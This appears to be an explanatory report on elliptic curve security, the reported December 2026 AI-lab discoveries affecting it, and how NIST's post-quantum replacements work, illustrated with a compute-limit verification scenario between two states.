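The number field sieve doesn't carry over to the elliptic curves in common use, because nobody knows how to break their points down into something like small primes. That leaves generic methods, which use only the rule for adding points. The standard one is Pollard's rho, which John Pollard published in 1978.

Like Shor's algorithm, Pollard's rho finds the secret number d for which the public key Q is d copies of G. The attacker moves from point to point by a fixed rule that behaves almost randomly, tracking how many copies of G and Q make up each point. When two different pairs of counts produce the same point, they give an equation for d. In a toy group of seven points, suppose two copies of G plus one of Q equal six copies of G plus two of Q. Then Q equals −4 copies of G, and because the counts repeat every seven, d is 3.

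A match becomes likely after about as many steps as the square root of the number of points, for the same reason that two people in a fairly small group often share a birthday. A 256-bit curve therefore has a security level of only about 128 bits. Splitting the work across many machines loses almost no efficiency, unlike splitting a search with Grover's algorithm. Each machine reports only the rare points that fit an agreed pattern, and a central computer looks for matches among them.

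ECDLP LIVE's *Hall of Fame*, a public table of curves and attacks on them, lists breaking P-384 as taking 2^192 steps. It still lists a 131-bit challenge set in 1997 by the company Certicom as unsolved. Solving that challenge would take about 2^65 steps, and breaking P-256 the same way would take 2^63 times as much work.

Victor Shoup proved in 1997 that no generic method can find a private key in far fewer steps than the square root of the number of possible keys. A much faster attack must therefore exploit something particular about the curve or the numbers that describe its points. Cryptographers avoid several families of curves with known shortcuts, but nobody has proved that the curves in use have none.

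### Faster algorithms that exist only in theory

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published proofs, about six hours apart, that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis holds that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case, and many results in computer science had assumed it. Akshima, Kiltz and others in Bochum, Germany, soon used OpenAI's method to design a subexponential algorithm for discrete logarithms on elliptic curves. Kaarelson did the same with Anthropic's method. In November Liu, Zhang and Ren at Zhejiang University added a version that uses no randomness, and people on social media announced that elliptic curve signatures had been broken.

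Their alarm was premature, because a subexponential running time describes only what happens as keys grow without limit. The Bochum algorithm takes 2^O(b/(log b)^(1/4)) steps on a b-bit curve, according to *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, a reader's note by kjfriedo on the Czech site Root.cz. The O stands for an unstated constant factor in the exponent. For b = 256 and base-2 logarithms, the exponent is about 152 times that constant, so the algorithm beats Pollard's rho on P-256 only if the constant is below about 0.84.

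The constants in the underlying proof are enormous. According to *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026), the running time that the proof guarantees for a broad class of logic problems beats trying every possibility only when the size of the problem, written in binary, has more than a billion digits.

Satoru Kanno, chief technology officer of the Japanese company GMO Connect, applied the Zhejiang procedure to P-256 in *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か* ("Has ECDSA really been broken?", 2026). One step of the procedure, a search through combinations, would alone take far more work than Pollard's rho. Kanno therefore sees no reason to lower the 128-bit estimate, but does not rule out that a different search method could make the procedure faster.

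### The announcements of December 2026

On 30 November the news site The Information reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solutions might break cryptography. The fields he named included factoring, discrete logarithms and lattice problems, according to int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026).

On 2 December the NSA published an advisory urging operators of US national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. Its press release, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), attributed part of the urgency to "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". "Frontier SI companies" (SI is the agencies' abbreviation for "Super Intelligence") had disclosed these discoveries to the government.

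The NSA called the discoveries a significant threat. The same day, it said in a joint statement with the cyber-defence agency CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. Valsorda suggests that the attack may be barely practical and that only a few organisations could afford to run it, in which case both statements would be accurate.

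Apple, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Cloudflare, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle jointly urged organisations to adopt post-quantum encryption "as soon as possible". Kovacs (2026) reports in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that Australian agencies also called for a faster transition.

British officials confirmed by 3 December that an undisclosed discovery affected cryptography in current use, but saw "no immediate threat". Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, recommended "a measured approach". His colleague Ollie Whitehouse told reporters on 4 December that the centre was not currently worried about criminals using AI to carry out such an attack.

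On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses "in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The companies described the weaknesses as mathematical, so they are not software bugs. They also said the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattice cryptography. Otto had linked the NSA's warning to those papers three days earlier, as had other journalists. Neither company will publish its methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

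The New York Times gave more detail on 7 December, citing people familiar with the matter. Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026) reports that they described "a serious mathematical attack" on elliptic curve cryptography, which Anthropic found in October and OpenAI largely reproduced in November. Some said the attack was more than theoretical and needed no quantum computer. One said it appeared to affect only a weaker version of elliptic curve cryptography. The newspaper could not establish how severe the weakness is.

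Outside experts may have to wait a long time for the details. According to *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have paused their research on breaking cryptography at the government's request. The NSA is also considering whether to require security clearances for such work, though one US official told the Times that the agency did not believe it could legally impose binding restrictions. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes a reply in which the NSA denied that it was "slowing down advances in technology".

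### Which algorithms the discovery affects

The NSA and the two companies have not named a broken algorithm. The most specific official clue is the advisory's list of what operators should look for in their systems. It covers algorithms outside the NSA's two approved sets, such as elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, the EdDSA family of signatures, and pairing-based cryptography. Pairings are operations on certain curves that some compact zero-knowledge proofs rely on. The NSA does not rank the listed curves against each other. Where operators cannot yet use post-quantum signatures for the keys at the top of a certificate chain, the NSA recommends RSA-3072 or P-384 and tolerates RSA-2048 for some older systems.

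Valsorda infers from this list that P-256 and Curve25519 are broken or much weaker than cryptographers thought. Both are 256-bit curves, Curve25519 is the basis of the most common EdDSA signature, and most pairings use groups of about the same size. He also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a new quantum algorithm would not be a significant threat without a big advance in quantum hardware, and the NSA mentions no such advance.

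The list is weaker evidence than it looks. *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026) points out that the NSA had already dropped P-256 from its approved algorithms in 2015. P-256 would therefore appear on the list with or without a new attack. EdDSA also includes a version called Ed448, whose curve takes about 2^223 steps to break with Pollard's rho, more than P-384 takes. The NSA would have had no obvious reason to include Ed448 if it had chosen its examples by strength, so the list seems to follow the agency's old approvals.

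The reported leaks are better evidence for Valsorda's reading than the list is, because the Times's sources independently mentioned elliptic curves and an attack that runs on ordinary computers. But "a weaker version" could mean all 256-bit curves or some narrower group.

The evidence on RSA is mixed. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed, and wrote: "Assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography." Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, argues in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that the continued approval of RSA suggests AI systems have made no progress on factoring. Wang also exempts RSA. The NSA's advice carries more weight than Prince's, because the agency knows what the companies disclosed and still recommends RSA-3072 for its own most sensitive systems.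 Prince was urging people to replace both methods, which quantum computers threaten anyway, so his advice would make sense even if the discovery affected only elliptic curves.

The subexponential algorithms from October probably don't explain the warning, although kjfriedo suggests they do. They apply to P-384 as much as to P-256, and nobody has shown that they save any work on either.

A more specific rumour appeared in early December. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, reports speculation that a new algorithm lowers the security level of an N-bit elliptic curve from N/2 to N/3 bits and leaves RSA unchanged. Eli Ben-Sasson, CEO of the cryptography company StarkWare, gave a similar estimate, which *StarkWare CEO Warns Potential Algorithm Could Threaten 256-Bit Elliptic-Curve Systems* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes as unconfirmed.

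| Curve | Security level against public attacks | Level if the rumour is true |
|---|---|---|
| P-256 | 128 bits | 85 bits |
| P-384 | 192 bits | 128 bits |
| P-521 | About 260 bits | About 174 bits |

The rumour would explain why the NSA still accepts P-384, whose security would fall to the level that P-256 was supposed to have. But anyone who had read the advisory could have invented a rumour to fit it. Wang also speculates that the NSA has known about the weakness since 2015 and that AI models have rediscovered it.

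### What a fall from 128 to 90 bits would cost an attacker

If a hypothetical new attack lowered the security level of P-256 from 128 to 90 bits, the work needed to break a key would fall by a factor of 2^38, or about 275 billion. A machine that takes 10^18 steps a second would need about 39 years to break one key, down from ten trillion years. If the attack could be split across machines as easily as Pollard's rho, a thousand of them would finish in two weeks.

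Cook estimates that breaking 85-bit security might cost about $100 million, with a plausible range from $10 million to $1 billion. Each extra bit doubles the cost, so if the $100 million figure is right, breaking 90-bit security would cost about $3.2 billion. Breaking 128-bit security would cost about $9 × 10^20, which is millions of times the world's annual economic output.

In the compute-limit example, state A could afford $3.2 billion to break a single valuable key, such as one that signs the firmware of many chips. To forge usage reports from 8,000 chips, it would have to break 8,000 different keys. Breaking each one separately would cost about $26 trillion. But Fabian Kuhn and René Struik showed in 2001 that points stored while breaking one key with Pollard's rho help break others on the same curve, so the total cost grows only with the square root of the number of keys. If the new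 attack had the same property, A would pay about 89 times the price of one key, or roughly $290 billion.

That is still more than A would plausibly spend to hide one training run. But each bit of security the curve loses halves the price. At 80 bits, breaking one key would cost about $3 million and breaking all 8,000 about $280 million. A could run the attack on ordinary hardware without B detecting it.

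## How the post-quantum replacements work

The replacements for RSA and elliptic curves rest on problems that neither Shor's algorithm nor any publicly known method for ordinary computers solves quickly. In 2016 NIST asked cryptographers to propose algorithms built on such problems. According to NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Key-Encapsulation Mechanism Standard* (2024), it chose four of the 82 candidates it received after three rounds of analysis. Three use lattices: ML-KEM for key exchange, and ML-DSA and FN-DSA for signatures. The fourth, SLH-DSA, makes signatures using only hash functions.

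A lattice is a regular grid of points. On a flat sheet, anyone can see which point is nearest to a given spot, but nobody knows a fast way to find it in hundreds of dimensions. The problem can also be written as a set of equations with small errors, which is easier to follow.

### Equations with small errors

In this example, all arithmetic uses remainders after division by 97, so 101 counts as 4. Two secret numbers, x and y, satisfy 30x + 41y = 4 and 61x + 83y = 11. School algebra is enough to find them. Subtracting twice the first equation from the second gives x + y = 3. Subtracting 30 times that from the first gives 11y = −86, which is the same as 11y = 11. So y is 1 and x is 2. A computer can solve hundreds of such equations with hundreds of unknowns in a fraction of a second.

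Now suppose the publisher of the equations adds 1 to the first right-hand side and subtracts 1 from the second, making them 5 and 10. The same algebra gives x = 26 and y = 71, which are far from the secret values. Each step multiplies and adds equations, so the errors grow until they obscure the answer.

An attacker who knows that each error is −1, 0 or 1 can still try all nine combinations. If the attacker also knows that neither secret is larger than 2, only the right combination fits. But ML-KEM-768, the version NIST recommends by default, has 768 unknowns and errors from −2 to 2, which makes 5^768 combinations, or about 10^537. The best known attacks search the lattice and are far quicker than trying every combination, but they still take impossibly long.

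Oded Regev introduced the problem, called "learning with errors", in 2005. He proved that a fast method for solving random cases of it would give a fast quantum algorithm for the hardest cases of certain lattice problems. The proof gives some reason to trust the general design, but it does not show how large the numbers must be in practice.

### Building ML-KEM

In the compute-limit example, state A needs to share a key with the trusted data centre before it sends a training record. Suppose the data centre publishes the two noisy equations, 30x + 41y ≈ 5 and 61x + 83y ≈ 10, and keeps x = 2 and y = 1 as its private key.

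To send one bit, A adds the two equations and gets 91x + 27y ≈ 15. It then adds small errors, which gives 92x + 27y ≈ 16. If the bit is 0, A sends 92, 27 and 16. If the bit is 1, A adds 48, about half of 97, to the last number and sends 92, 27 and 64. The data centre puts its secrets into the left side and gets 211, which is 17 modulo 97. Subtracting 17 from 64 leaves 47, which is close to 48, so the bit is 1. If the bit were 0, subtracting 17 from 16 would leave −1, which is close to 0. An eavesdropper who doesn't know x and y can't tell an equation that is nearly right from one that is wrong by half the range.

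The real algorithm uses remainders after division by 3,329 and sends 256 bits at a time. It also wraps the encryption in some extra steps:

1. The data centre expands a random 32-byte seed into the coefficients of the equations, picks its small secrets and errors, and calculates the right-hand sides. Its public key consists of the seed and the right-hand sides.
2. State A picks a random 256-bit message and hashes it together with a hash of the public key. The result gives A both the shared key and a seed for all the small random numbers it needs in the next step.
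3. A encrypts the message as in the toy example and sends the encrypted text, or ciphertext.
4. The data centre decrypts the message and repeats A's hash to get the same shared key. It then encrypts the message again and checks that this produces exactly the ciphertext it received.

Without the last check, an attacker could send slightly altered ciphertexts and work out the private key by seeing which ones the data centre failed to decrypt. If the check fails, the data centre carries on with a random-looking key, so the sender learns nothing. NIST forbids using the encryption without these steps.

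The errors could add up to more than a quarter of the range and flip a bit. For ML-KEM-768, NIST puts the chance of a failed exchange at 2^−164.8, or less than one in 10^49.

### What the module structure saves

A plain system of 768 equations in 768 unknowns has 589,824 coefficients. ML-KEM-768 divides them into nine square blocks, each with 256 rows, and only the first row of each block is random. Each later row is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last number moved to the front and its sign reversed. In a block of four, a first row of 1, 2, 3, 4 gives a second row of −4, 1, 2, 3. The whole system therefore depends on 2,304 random numbers. Such a block behaves like a polynomial, and mathematicians call a list of such polynomials a module, hence the "M" in ML-KEM. A lattice with this regularity is called a structured lattice.

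Each right-hand side is now a polynomial with 256 coefficients, so one combined equation can carry 256 bits instead of the single bit in the toy example. FrodoKEM, a key exchange that uses learning with errors without this polynomial structure, has to publish eight sets of right-hand sides and send eight combined equations. Its middle version has a public key of 15,632 bytes, about 13 times as large as ML-KEM-768's 1,184 bytes.

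The structure also speeds up the arithmetic. Multiplying two polynomials of 256 coefficients term by term takes 65,536 multiplications. ML-KEM instead uses the number-theoretic transform, a variant of the Fourier transform, which cuts the count to about 3,600. In an evaluation for the Japanese government, CRYPTREC (2026) found ML-KEM faster than traditional schemes, though its larger keys and ciphertexts may cause problems on devices with little memory.

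The drawback is that attackers may be able to exploit a regular pattern. Ryan (2026) notes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the most practical attacks so far ignore the pattern and treat structured lattices as ordinary ones.

### Lattice signatures

An ML-DSA private key is also a set of small secret numbers, and the public key is a set of noisy equations that those numbers satisfy. The signer has to prove that it knows the numbers without revealing them. NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard* describes the method as an adaptation of an older signature scheme by Claus Schnorr.

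The signer first picks a set of random numbers, called the mask, then puts them into the equations in place of the secrets and rounds the results. Next, the signer hashes the rounded results together with the message. The hash determines a challenge, which in ML-DSA-65, the middle version, is a list of 256 numbers, of which 49 are 1 or −1 and the rest are 0. The signer then multiplies the secrets by the challenge, adds the mask, and publishes the sum with the hash.

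To check the signature, B puts the published sum into the equations and subtracts the challenge times the public right-hand sides. The secrets cancel, and rounding removes the small errors that remain, so B gets the same rounded results as the signer and can repeat the hash. B also checks that the published numbers are small, since otherwise anyone could forge a signature with school algebra.

The published sum could still leak the secret. Suppose the mask lies between −100 and 100 and the secret contributes at most 5 in either direction. A sum of 104 would show that the secret contributed at least 4. The signer therefore publishes a sum only if it lies between −95 and 95, where every value is equally likely whatever the secret is, and otherwise starts again with a new mask. Signing with ML-DSA-65 takes about five attempts on average. The signer must never use the same mask for two messages,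 because subtracting one sum from the other would remove the mask and expose the secret.

An attacker who wants the private key has to solve the learning with errors problem. Forging a signature without the key requires solving a different lattice problem, in which the attacker must find small numbers that satisfy a set of equations and also match a hash. NIST describes this second problem as a nonstandard variant of an established one.

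FN-DSA instead relies on a lattice problem called NTRU. The signer hashes the message to a point in space and uses its private key, a set of short steps between lattice points, to find a lattice point nearby. The public key is enough to check that the point belongs to the lattice, but not to find a close one. At the lowest strength, an FN-DSA signature is 666 bytes, compared with 2,420 for ML-DSA. But signing normally uses floating-point arithmetic, in which small rounding differences can cause errors or leak the key. NIST bans such arithmetic from ML-KEM and ML-DSA because of the risk of rounding errors.

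### Signing with hashes alone

Leslie Lamport described the simplest hash-based signature in 1979. To sign a report whose hash is 256 bits long, a chip first generates two random 256-bit numbers for each of the hash's 256 positions, one to stand for 0 and one for 1. It then hashes all 512 numbers and publishes the results as its public key.

If the report's hash begins 1, 0, 1, the chip reveals the "1" number for the first position, the "0" number for the second, the "1" number for the third, and so on. B hashes each revealed number and compares the result with the public key. A different report has a different hash, so a forger would need at least one number that the chip has kept secret. The forger could get it only by running the hash function backwards. The public key takes 16,384 bytes and the signature takes 8,192.

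The chip can safely use such a key only once. After two signatures, both numbers are public at about half of the positions, and a forger has to find a report whose hash matches the published numbers at the other 128. That takes about 2^128 attempts, which is infeasible. But a third signature reduces the positions left to match to about 64, and a fourth to about 32. A forgery then takes about four billion attempts, which a laptop could make in minutes.

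Robert Winternitz's method shortens the signatures by using chains of hashes. The chip writes the report's hash as 64 digits, each from 0 to 15, and prepares one secret number for each digit. Hashing each secret number 15 times gives its public value. To sign the digit 6, the chip reveals the result of the sixth hash, and B hashes it nine more times to reach the public value. Anyone could hash the revealed number once more and turn the 6 into a 7, so the chip also signs a checksum that falls whenever a digit rises. To lower the checksum, a forger would have to run a hash backwards. The checksum adds three digits, so the signature contains 67 numbers and takes 2,144 bytes.

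### Joining one-time keys in a tree

A chip that signs a report every minute would use up more than half a million one-time keys a year, and B would need a public key for each. Ralph Merkle solved this problem in 1979 with a tree of hashes.

With eight one-time keys, for example, the chip hashes each public key, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs, giving four hashes, then two, then one. This final hash, the root, is the only public key B has to store, and it takes 32 bytes.

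When the chip signs with its fifth key, it sends the one-time signature and three hashes from the tree: the hash of the sixth key, the combined hash of the seventh and eighth, and the combined hash of the first four. B works out the fifth public key from the signature, hashes it, combines the result with each of the three hashes in turn, and checks that the final hash matches the root. Each extra level doubles the number of keys but adds only one hash to a signature, so with about a million keys, each signature includes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

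LMS and XMSS are two standard forms of this design. Both combine Winternitz chains with a Merkle tree. XMSS also mixes different random values into each hash, which makes it slower but means its security proof can assume less about the hash function. An LMS tree with 20 levels has 1,048,576 keys, enough for almost two years at one signature a minute, and a tree with 25 levels would last about 64 years. The chip has to calculate every one-time key before it can publish the root, which takes about nine billion hashes for 20 levels with the most compact signatures. Both standards therefore allow a tree of trees, in which keys in an upper tree sign the roots of lower trees that the chip builds later.

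The signer must keep count of the keys it has used. A power cut at the wrong moment or a restored backup can reset the counter and make the chip use a key twice. For ordinary operators this would be an accident, but in arms control the owner of the chips may want it to happen. If A can turn back the counter in one of its own chips, it can get two signatures from one key and then forge reports much more easily. NIST allows LMS and XMSS signing only in hardware that cannot export the private keys.

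### SLH-DSA, which keeps no count

SLH-DSA needs no counter because each key pair contains so many smaller keys that the signer can pick one at random for each signature. SLH-DSA-128s, its most compact form, has 2^63 of these smaller keys, all derived from one secret seed. NIST's *Stateless Hash-Based Digital Signature Standard* describes the full construction.

The signer hashes the message with some random data. Part of the result selects one of the 2^63 keys, and the signer uses that key to sign the rest. Two messages will occasionally select the same key, so each key must stay secure after signing a few messages. A key consists of 14 small trees with 4,096 secret numbers apiece, and a signature reveals one number from each tree. The chance that another message signed with the same key needs only numbers already revealed is 1 in 2^168 after one signature and about 1 in 2^126 after eight.

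Seven layers of XMSS trees sit above these keys. Each tree has nine levels, and its keys are used to sign the roots of the trees below it. The signer builds only the seven trees on the path from the selected key to the top. This still takes about two million hashes per signature, while checking a signature takes about 2,000. Another version, SLH-DSA-128f, signs faster, but its signatures are more than twice as long.

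NIST designed these versions for up to 2^64 signatures per key, which would take 58 years to use up at ten billion a second. Few signers need that many. *Additional SLH-DSA Parameter Sets for Limited Signature Use Cases* (Moody and Dang, 2026) proposes six versions for signing software, firmware and certificates, with smaller signatures and a limit of 2^24 signatures per key. A chip signing once a minute would take almost 32 years to reach that limit, but it would again need a counter or some other safeguard to avoid exceeding it.

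### Why hashes are the safest assumption

RSA, elliptic curve and ML-DSA signatures all start by hashing the message, so a serious failure of the hash function would break them as well. ML-DSA also needs its lattice problems to stay hard, while a hash-based signature needs only a secure hash function. In 1990 John Rompel proved that secure signatures can be built from any one-way function, which is a function that is easy to calculate and hard to reverse. Every signature scheme also contains such a function, since it must be hard to get from the public key back to the private one, so no scheme can rest on a weaker assumption than the existence of one-way functions.

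That theorem covers hash-based signatures in general, but a particular hash function could still fail. Shor's algorithm doesn't work on hash functions, however, and the record of older ones is encouraging. MD5 and SHA-1 failed because researchers learned to make collisions, but nobody has found a practical way to reverse either. Quarkslab's *SLHDSA* explains that SLH-DSA relies on the difficulty of reversing the hash and on related properties, not on the difficulty of finding collisions.

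Collisions do matter if the signer is dishonest. NIST warns that the owner of an SLH-DSA key could find a collision and use it to prepare two messages with the same signature. For SLH-DSA-128s this takes roughly 2^115 hashes, which is infeasible but below the 128-bit level its name suggests. In the example, A owns the chips and has a motive to try, so B might prefer a larger version of SLH-DSA.

### Other foundations for key exchange

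Hashes cannot replace ML-KEM in the same way. In 1989 Russell Impagliazzo and Steven Rudich showed that no method can build secure key exchange from a hash function without exploiting how the function works inside, so a replacement needs some other hard problem.

One candidate uses error-correcting codes, which add extra bits to a message so that the receiver can repair any that flip in transit. Repairing them is easy with a well-designed code, but nobody knows a fast method for a random one. Robert McEliece turned this into encryption in 1978. In the modern version, Classic McEliece, the public key is a well-designed code disguised as a random one. The sender flips a secret set of bits, and only the owner of the private key, who knows the original code, can find them. Cryptographers have studied this idea for longer than any other post-quantum proposal. Classic McEliece ciphertexts are only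 about 100 to 200 bytes, but the smallest public key is 261,120 bytes.

HQC also uses codes, but works more like ML-KEM. Its public key is a noisy equation in bits, and a publicly known code removes the noise left at the end of decryption. At the lowest security level, its public key takes a little over 2,000 bytes and its ciphertext about 4,400. HQC doesn't rely on lattices, but it keeps these sizes down with a repeating pattern similar to the one in ML-KEM. FrodoKEM uses lattices without such a pattern. An attack that works only on patterned lattices would not break FrodoKEM, but a fast method for solving learning with errors in general would break both FrodoKEM and ML-KEM.

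### Sizes, and a cluster that signs every minute

NIST groups these algorithms into strength categories by comparing them with AES or a standard hash function. ML-KEM-768 and ML-DSA-65 are in category 3, so breaking them should take at least as much work as finding a 192-bit AES key. ML-DSA-44 is in category 2, and the two SLH-DSA versions in the table are in category 1, which corresponds to a 128-bit AES key.

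The last column of the table shows how much signature data a cluster of 100,000 chips would produce in a day if each chip signed one report a minute, for a total of 144 million signatures. ECDSA is the standard elliptic curve signature.

| Algorithm | Use | Public key (bytes) | Signature or ciphertext (bytes) | Signature data per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA on P-256 | Signature | 64 | 64 | 9 GB |
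| LMS, 20 levels | Signature | 56 | 1,772 | 255 GB |
| ML-DSA-44 | Signature | 1,312 | 2,420 | 348 GB |
| ML-DSA-65 | Signature | 1,952 | 3,309 | 476 GB |
| SLH-DSA-128s | Signature | 32 | 7,856 | 1.13 TB |
| SLH-DSA-128f | Signature | 32 | 17,088 | 2.46 TB |
| ML-KEM-768 | Key exchange | 1,184 | 1,088 | – |
| FrodoKEM-976 | Key exchange | 15,632 | 15,792 | – |

Moving from ECDSA to ML-DSA-65 would add 467 GB of data a day, or about 43 megabits a second on average, which is less than many home internet connections can carry. If B keeps every signature as evidence, the extra data would add up to about 171 TB a year, which fits on roughly a dozen hard drives. SLH-DSA-128s would add 1.12 TB a day, or about 410 TB a year. The million chips in the compute-limit example would produce ten times as much, which is still manageable for a state. These figures fit Harack and colleagues' expectation that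 the extra load would be minor.

A and B could cut the data further with another Merkle tree. If each chip sends a report every minute but signs only the root of a tree of the last 60 reports, once an hour, the cluster produces about 8 GB of ML-DSA-65 signatures a day. That is less than it would produce by signing every minute with ECDSA, but B would have to wait up to an hour to authenticate a report.

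### Which standards are final

NIST finalized ML-KEM, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA as the US standards FIPS 203, 204 and 205 in August 2024. It has since listed errors in FIPS 203 and 204 that it will correct in a later revision. It had already approved LMS and XMSS in 2020. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner et al., 2026), the guide to the changeover that NIST finished in October 2026, identifies the standards that products will have to stop using and their replacements.

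A draft of the smaller versions of SLH-DSA came out in April 2026, with comments due by June. The status of FN-DSA is less clear. A Federal Register notice (2024) listed its standard as planned. In December 2026 Ryan counted it among the standards, as FIPS 206, but that same week *Post-Quantum Cryptography, Explained* (Cintas, 2026) listed only ML-KEM, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. A and B would do well to treat FN-DSA as a draft until they have the final text.

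NIST chose HQC in 2025 as a backup for ML-KEM, in case lattice-based cryptography turns out to be weaker than expected. Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026) reports that the HQC standard was still unfinished in early December. NIST has not adopted Classic McEliece or FrodoKEM. If A and B had to abandon lattice-based cryptography in 2027, they could switch to SLH-DSA, LMS or XMSS for signatures, but they might have no final NIST standard for post-quantum key exchange.

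## How far the replacements can be trusted

Nobody has proved that lattice or code problems are hard, so trust in them comes mostly from years of failed attacks. Such trust has often been misplaced. Daniel Bernstein, a cryptographer who designed several of the candidates, reports in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (2023) that 33 of the 69 complete proposals that entered NIST's competition in 2017 had turned out to be weaker than NIST required. Of the 28 proposals that NIST's reviewers picked for the second round, 10 later failed. Nobody has broken the algorithms that NIST later standardized.

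### Rainbow, SIKE and HAWK

Two of the failures came very late in NIST's selection process, and neither attack needed a quantum computer. Rainbow, a signature scheme from 2005, was one of three signature finalists in February 2022, when Ward Beullens showed how to recover a private key for its smallest version in a weekend on a laptop. That summer Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke the smallest version of SIKE, a key exchange, in about an hour on a single processor core. NIST had advanced SIKE to a fourth round weeks earlier.

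A Rainbow public key is a set of quadratic equations that the signer built in layers and can solve one layer at a time. Beullens found that the layers also let an attacker recover part of the secret by solving a much smaller set of equations. In SIKE, each user keeps secret a map from one elliptic curve to another, but publishes where the map sends a few chosen points because the other user needs them to finish the exchange. Castryck and Decru combined those points with a theorem from 1997 to recover the map. Both attacks exploited something the designers had added to make the scheme smaller or to make it work. No comparable attack is known on the simpler underlying problems, which are solving a one-layer version of Rainbow and finding the secret map when its owner publishes no extra points.

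HAWK, a lattice signature scheme in a later NIST competition, had survived two years of expert review by July 2026. Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, then found an attack that roughly halves HAWK's security level. A version designed for 128 bits of security would provide about 64. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, before anyone had deployed it.

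HAWK relied on a different problem from ML-KEM's. Its public key describes a secretly rotated copy of a very simple lattice, the one made of all whole-number points, and an attacker has to undo the rotation. There had been some warning in 2024, when cryptographers found a fast attack on a version of the problem that used number systems of no practical interest. *Cryptanalysis of rank-2 module-LIP*, by Allombert, Pellet-Mary and van Woerden, extended the attack to any number system with at least one "real embedding", a way of fitting it inside the ordinary real numbers. HAWK's number system has none, so neither attack applied to it.

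### Attacks that turned out to be wrong

In April 2024, Chen (2024) claimed in *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* that a quantum algorithm could solve learning with errors in polynomial time, with the work growing as a fixed power of the problem's size. Eight days later, two researchers independently found a mistake in one of the last steps, which Chen could not repair. Even if correct, the algorithm would not have broken the main lattice schemes, because it applied only when the errors were small enough relative to the modulus. Aaronson (2024), in *That IACR preprint*, thought that a correct result would still have left those schemes in a precarious position, because one further improvement might break them.

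Daniel Simon's attempt in August 2026 failed faster. Simon claimed to solve the dihedral coset problem, in which a quantum computer receives many superpositions, each of two numbers that differ by the same secret amount, and must find that amount. Regev had shown two decades earlier that a general method for this would also solve some lattice problems. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) reports that Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry proved within days that the algorithm cannot work, however it is analyzed.

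Both episodes show that experts check such claims quickly when the author publishes them. The episodes are weaker evidence that lattices are safe, since one attack's failure gives little reason to think that untried attacks would also fail.

### Anthropic's lattice papers

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published several papers on lattices, produced with unreleased Claude models. The most prominent describes a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattices. Two numbers determine its running time: the degree n, which is the size of each polynomial block (256 in ML-KEM), and the rank k, which is the number of blocks along one side of the system (3 in ML-KEM-768). In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers formed that month, gives the running time as n^(poly(k) log n), where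 poly(k) is some fixed polynomial in k.

The improvement is large when the rank stays fixed and the degree n grows. In the best earlier attacks, the exponent grows in proportion to n, so raising the degree from 256 to 65,536 multiplies it by 256. The new running time is quasi-polynomial. It is a power of n^(log n), which equals 2^((log n)²) with base-2 logarithms. The same increase in degree raises (log n)² from 64 to 256, so the exponent only quadruples.

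ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and reach higher security levels by raising k, which makes the new attack much slower. CIRG used AI models to optimise the attack and found that it would still need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44, the smallest versions. At n = 256, n^(log n) is only 2^64, so the rank and the details that the formula leaves out must multiply the exponent by more than 15. That multiplier would have to fall to about 2 before the attack threatened a 128-bit security level.

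FN-DSA looks more exposed because its degree is 512 or 1,024 and its rank is only 2. The attack does not break FN-DSA, but Ryan lists it with ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the algorithms whose strength cryptographers should reassess.

The result continues a trend of attacks on structured lattices. Lattices of rank 1, called ideal lattices, have the most structure. Craig Gentry used them in 2009 in the first system for arbitrary calculations on encrypted data, and there is now a polynomial-time quantum attack on the ones he used. Bernstein concludes on his cr.yp.to blog (2026) that no expert would now recommend ideal lattices as a foundation for security. Anthropic's algorithm is slower than that attack, but it works at the higher ranks that the standards use.

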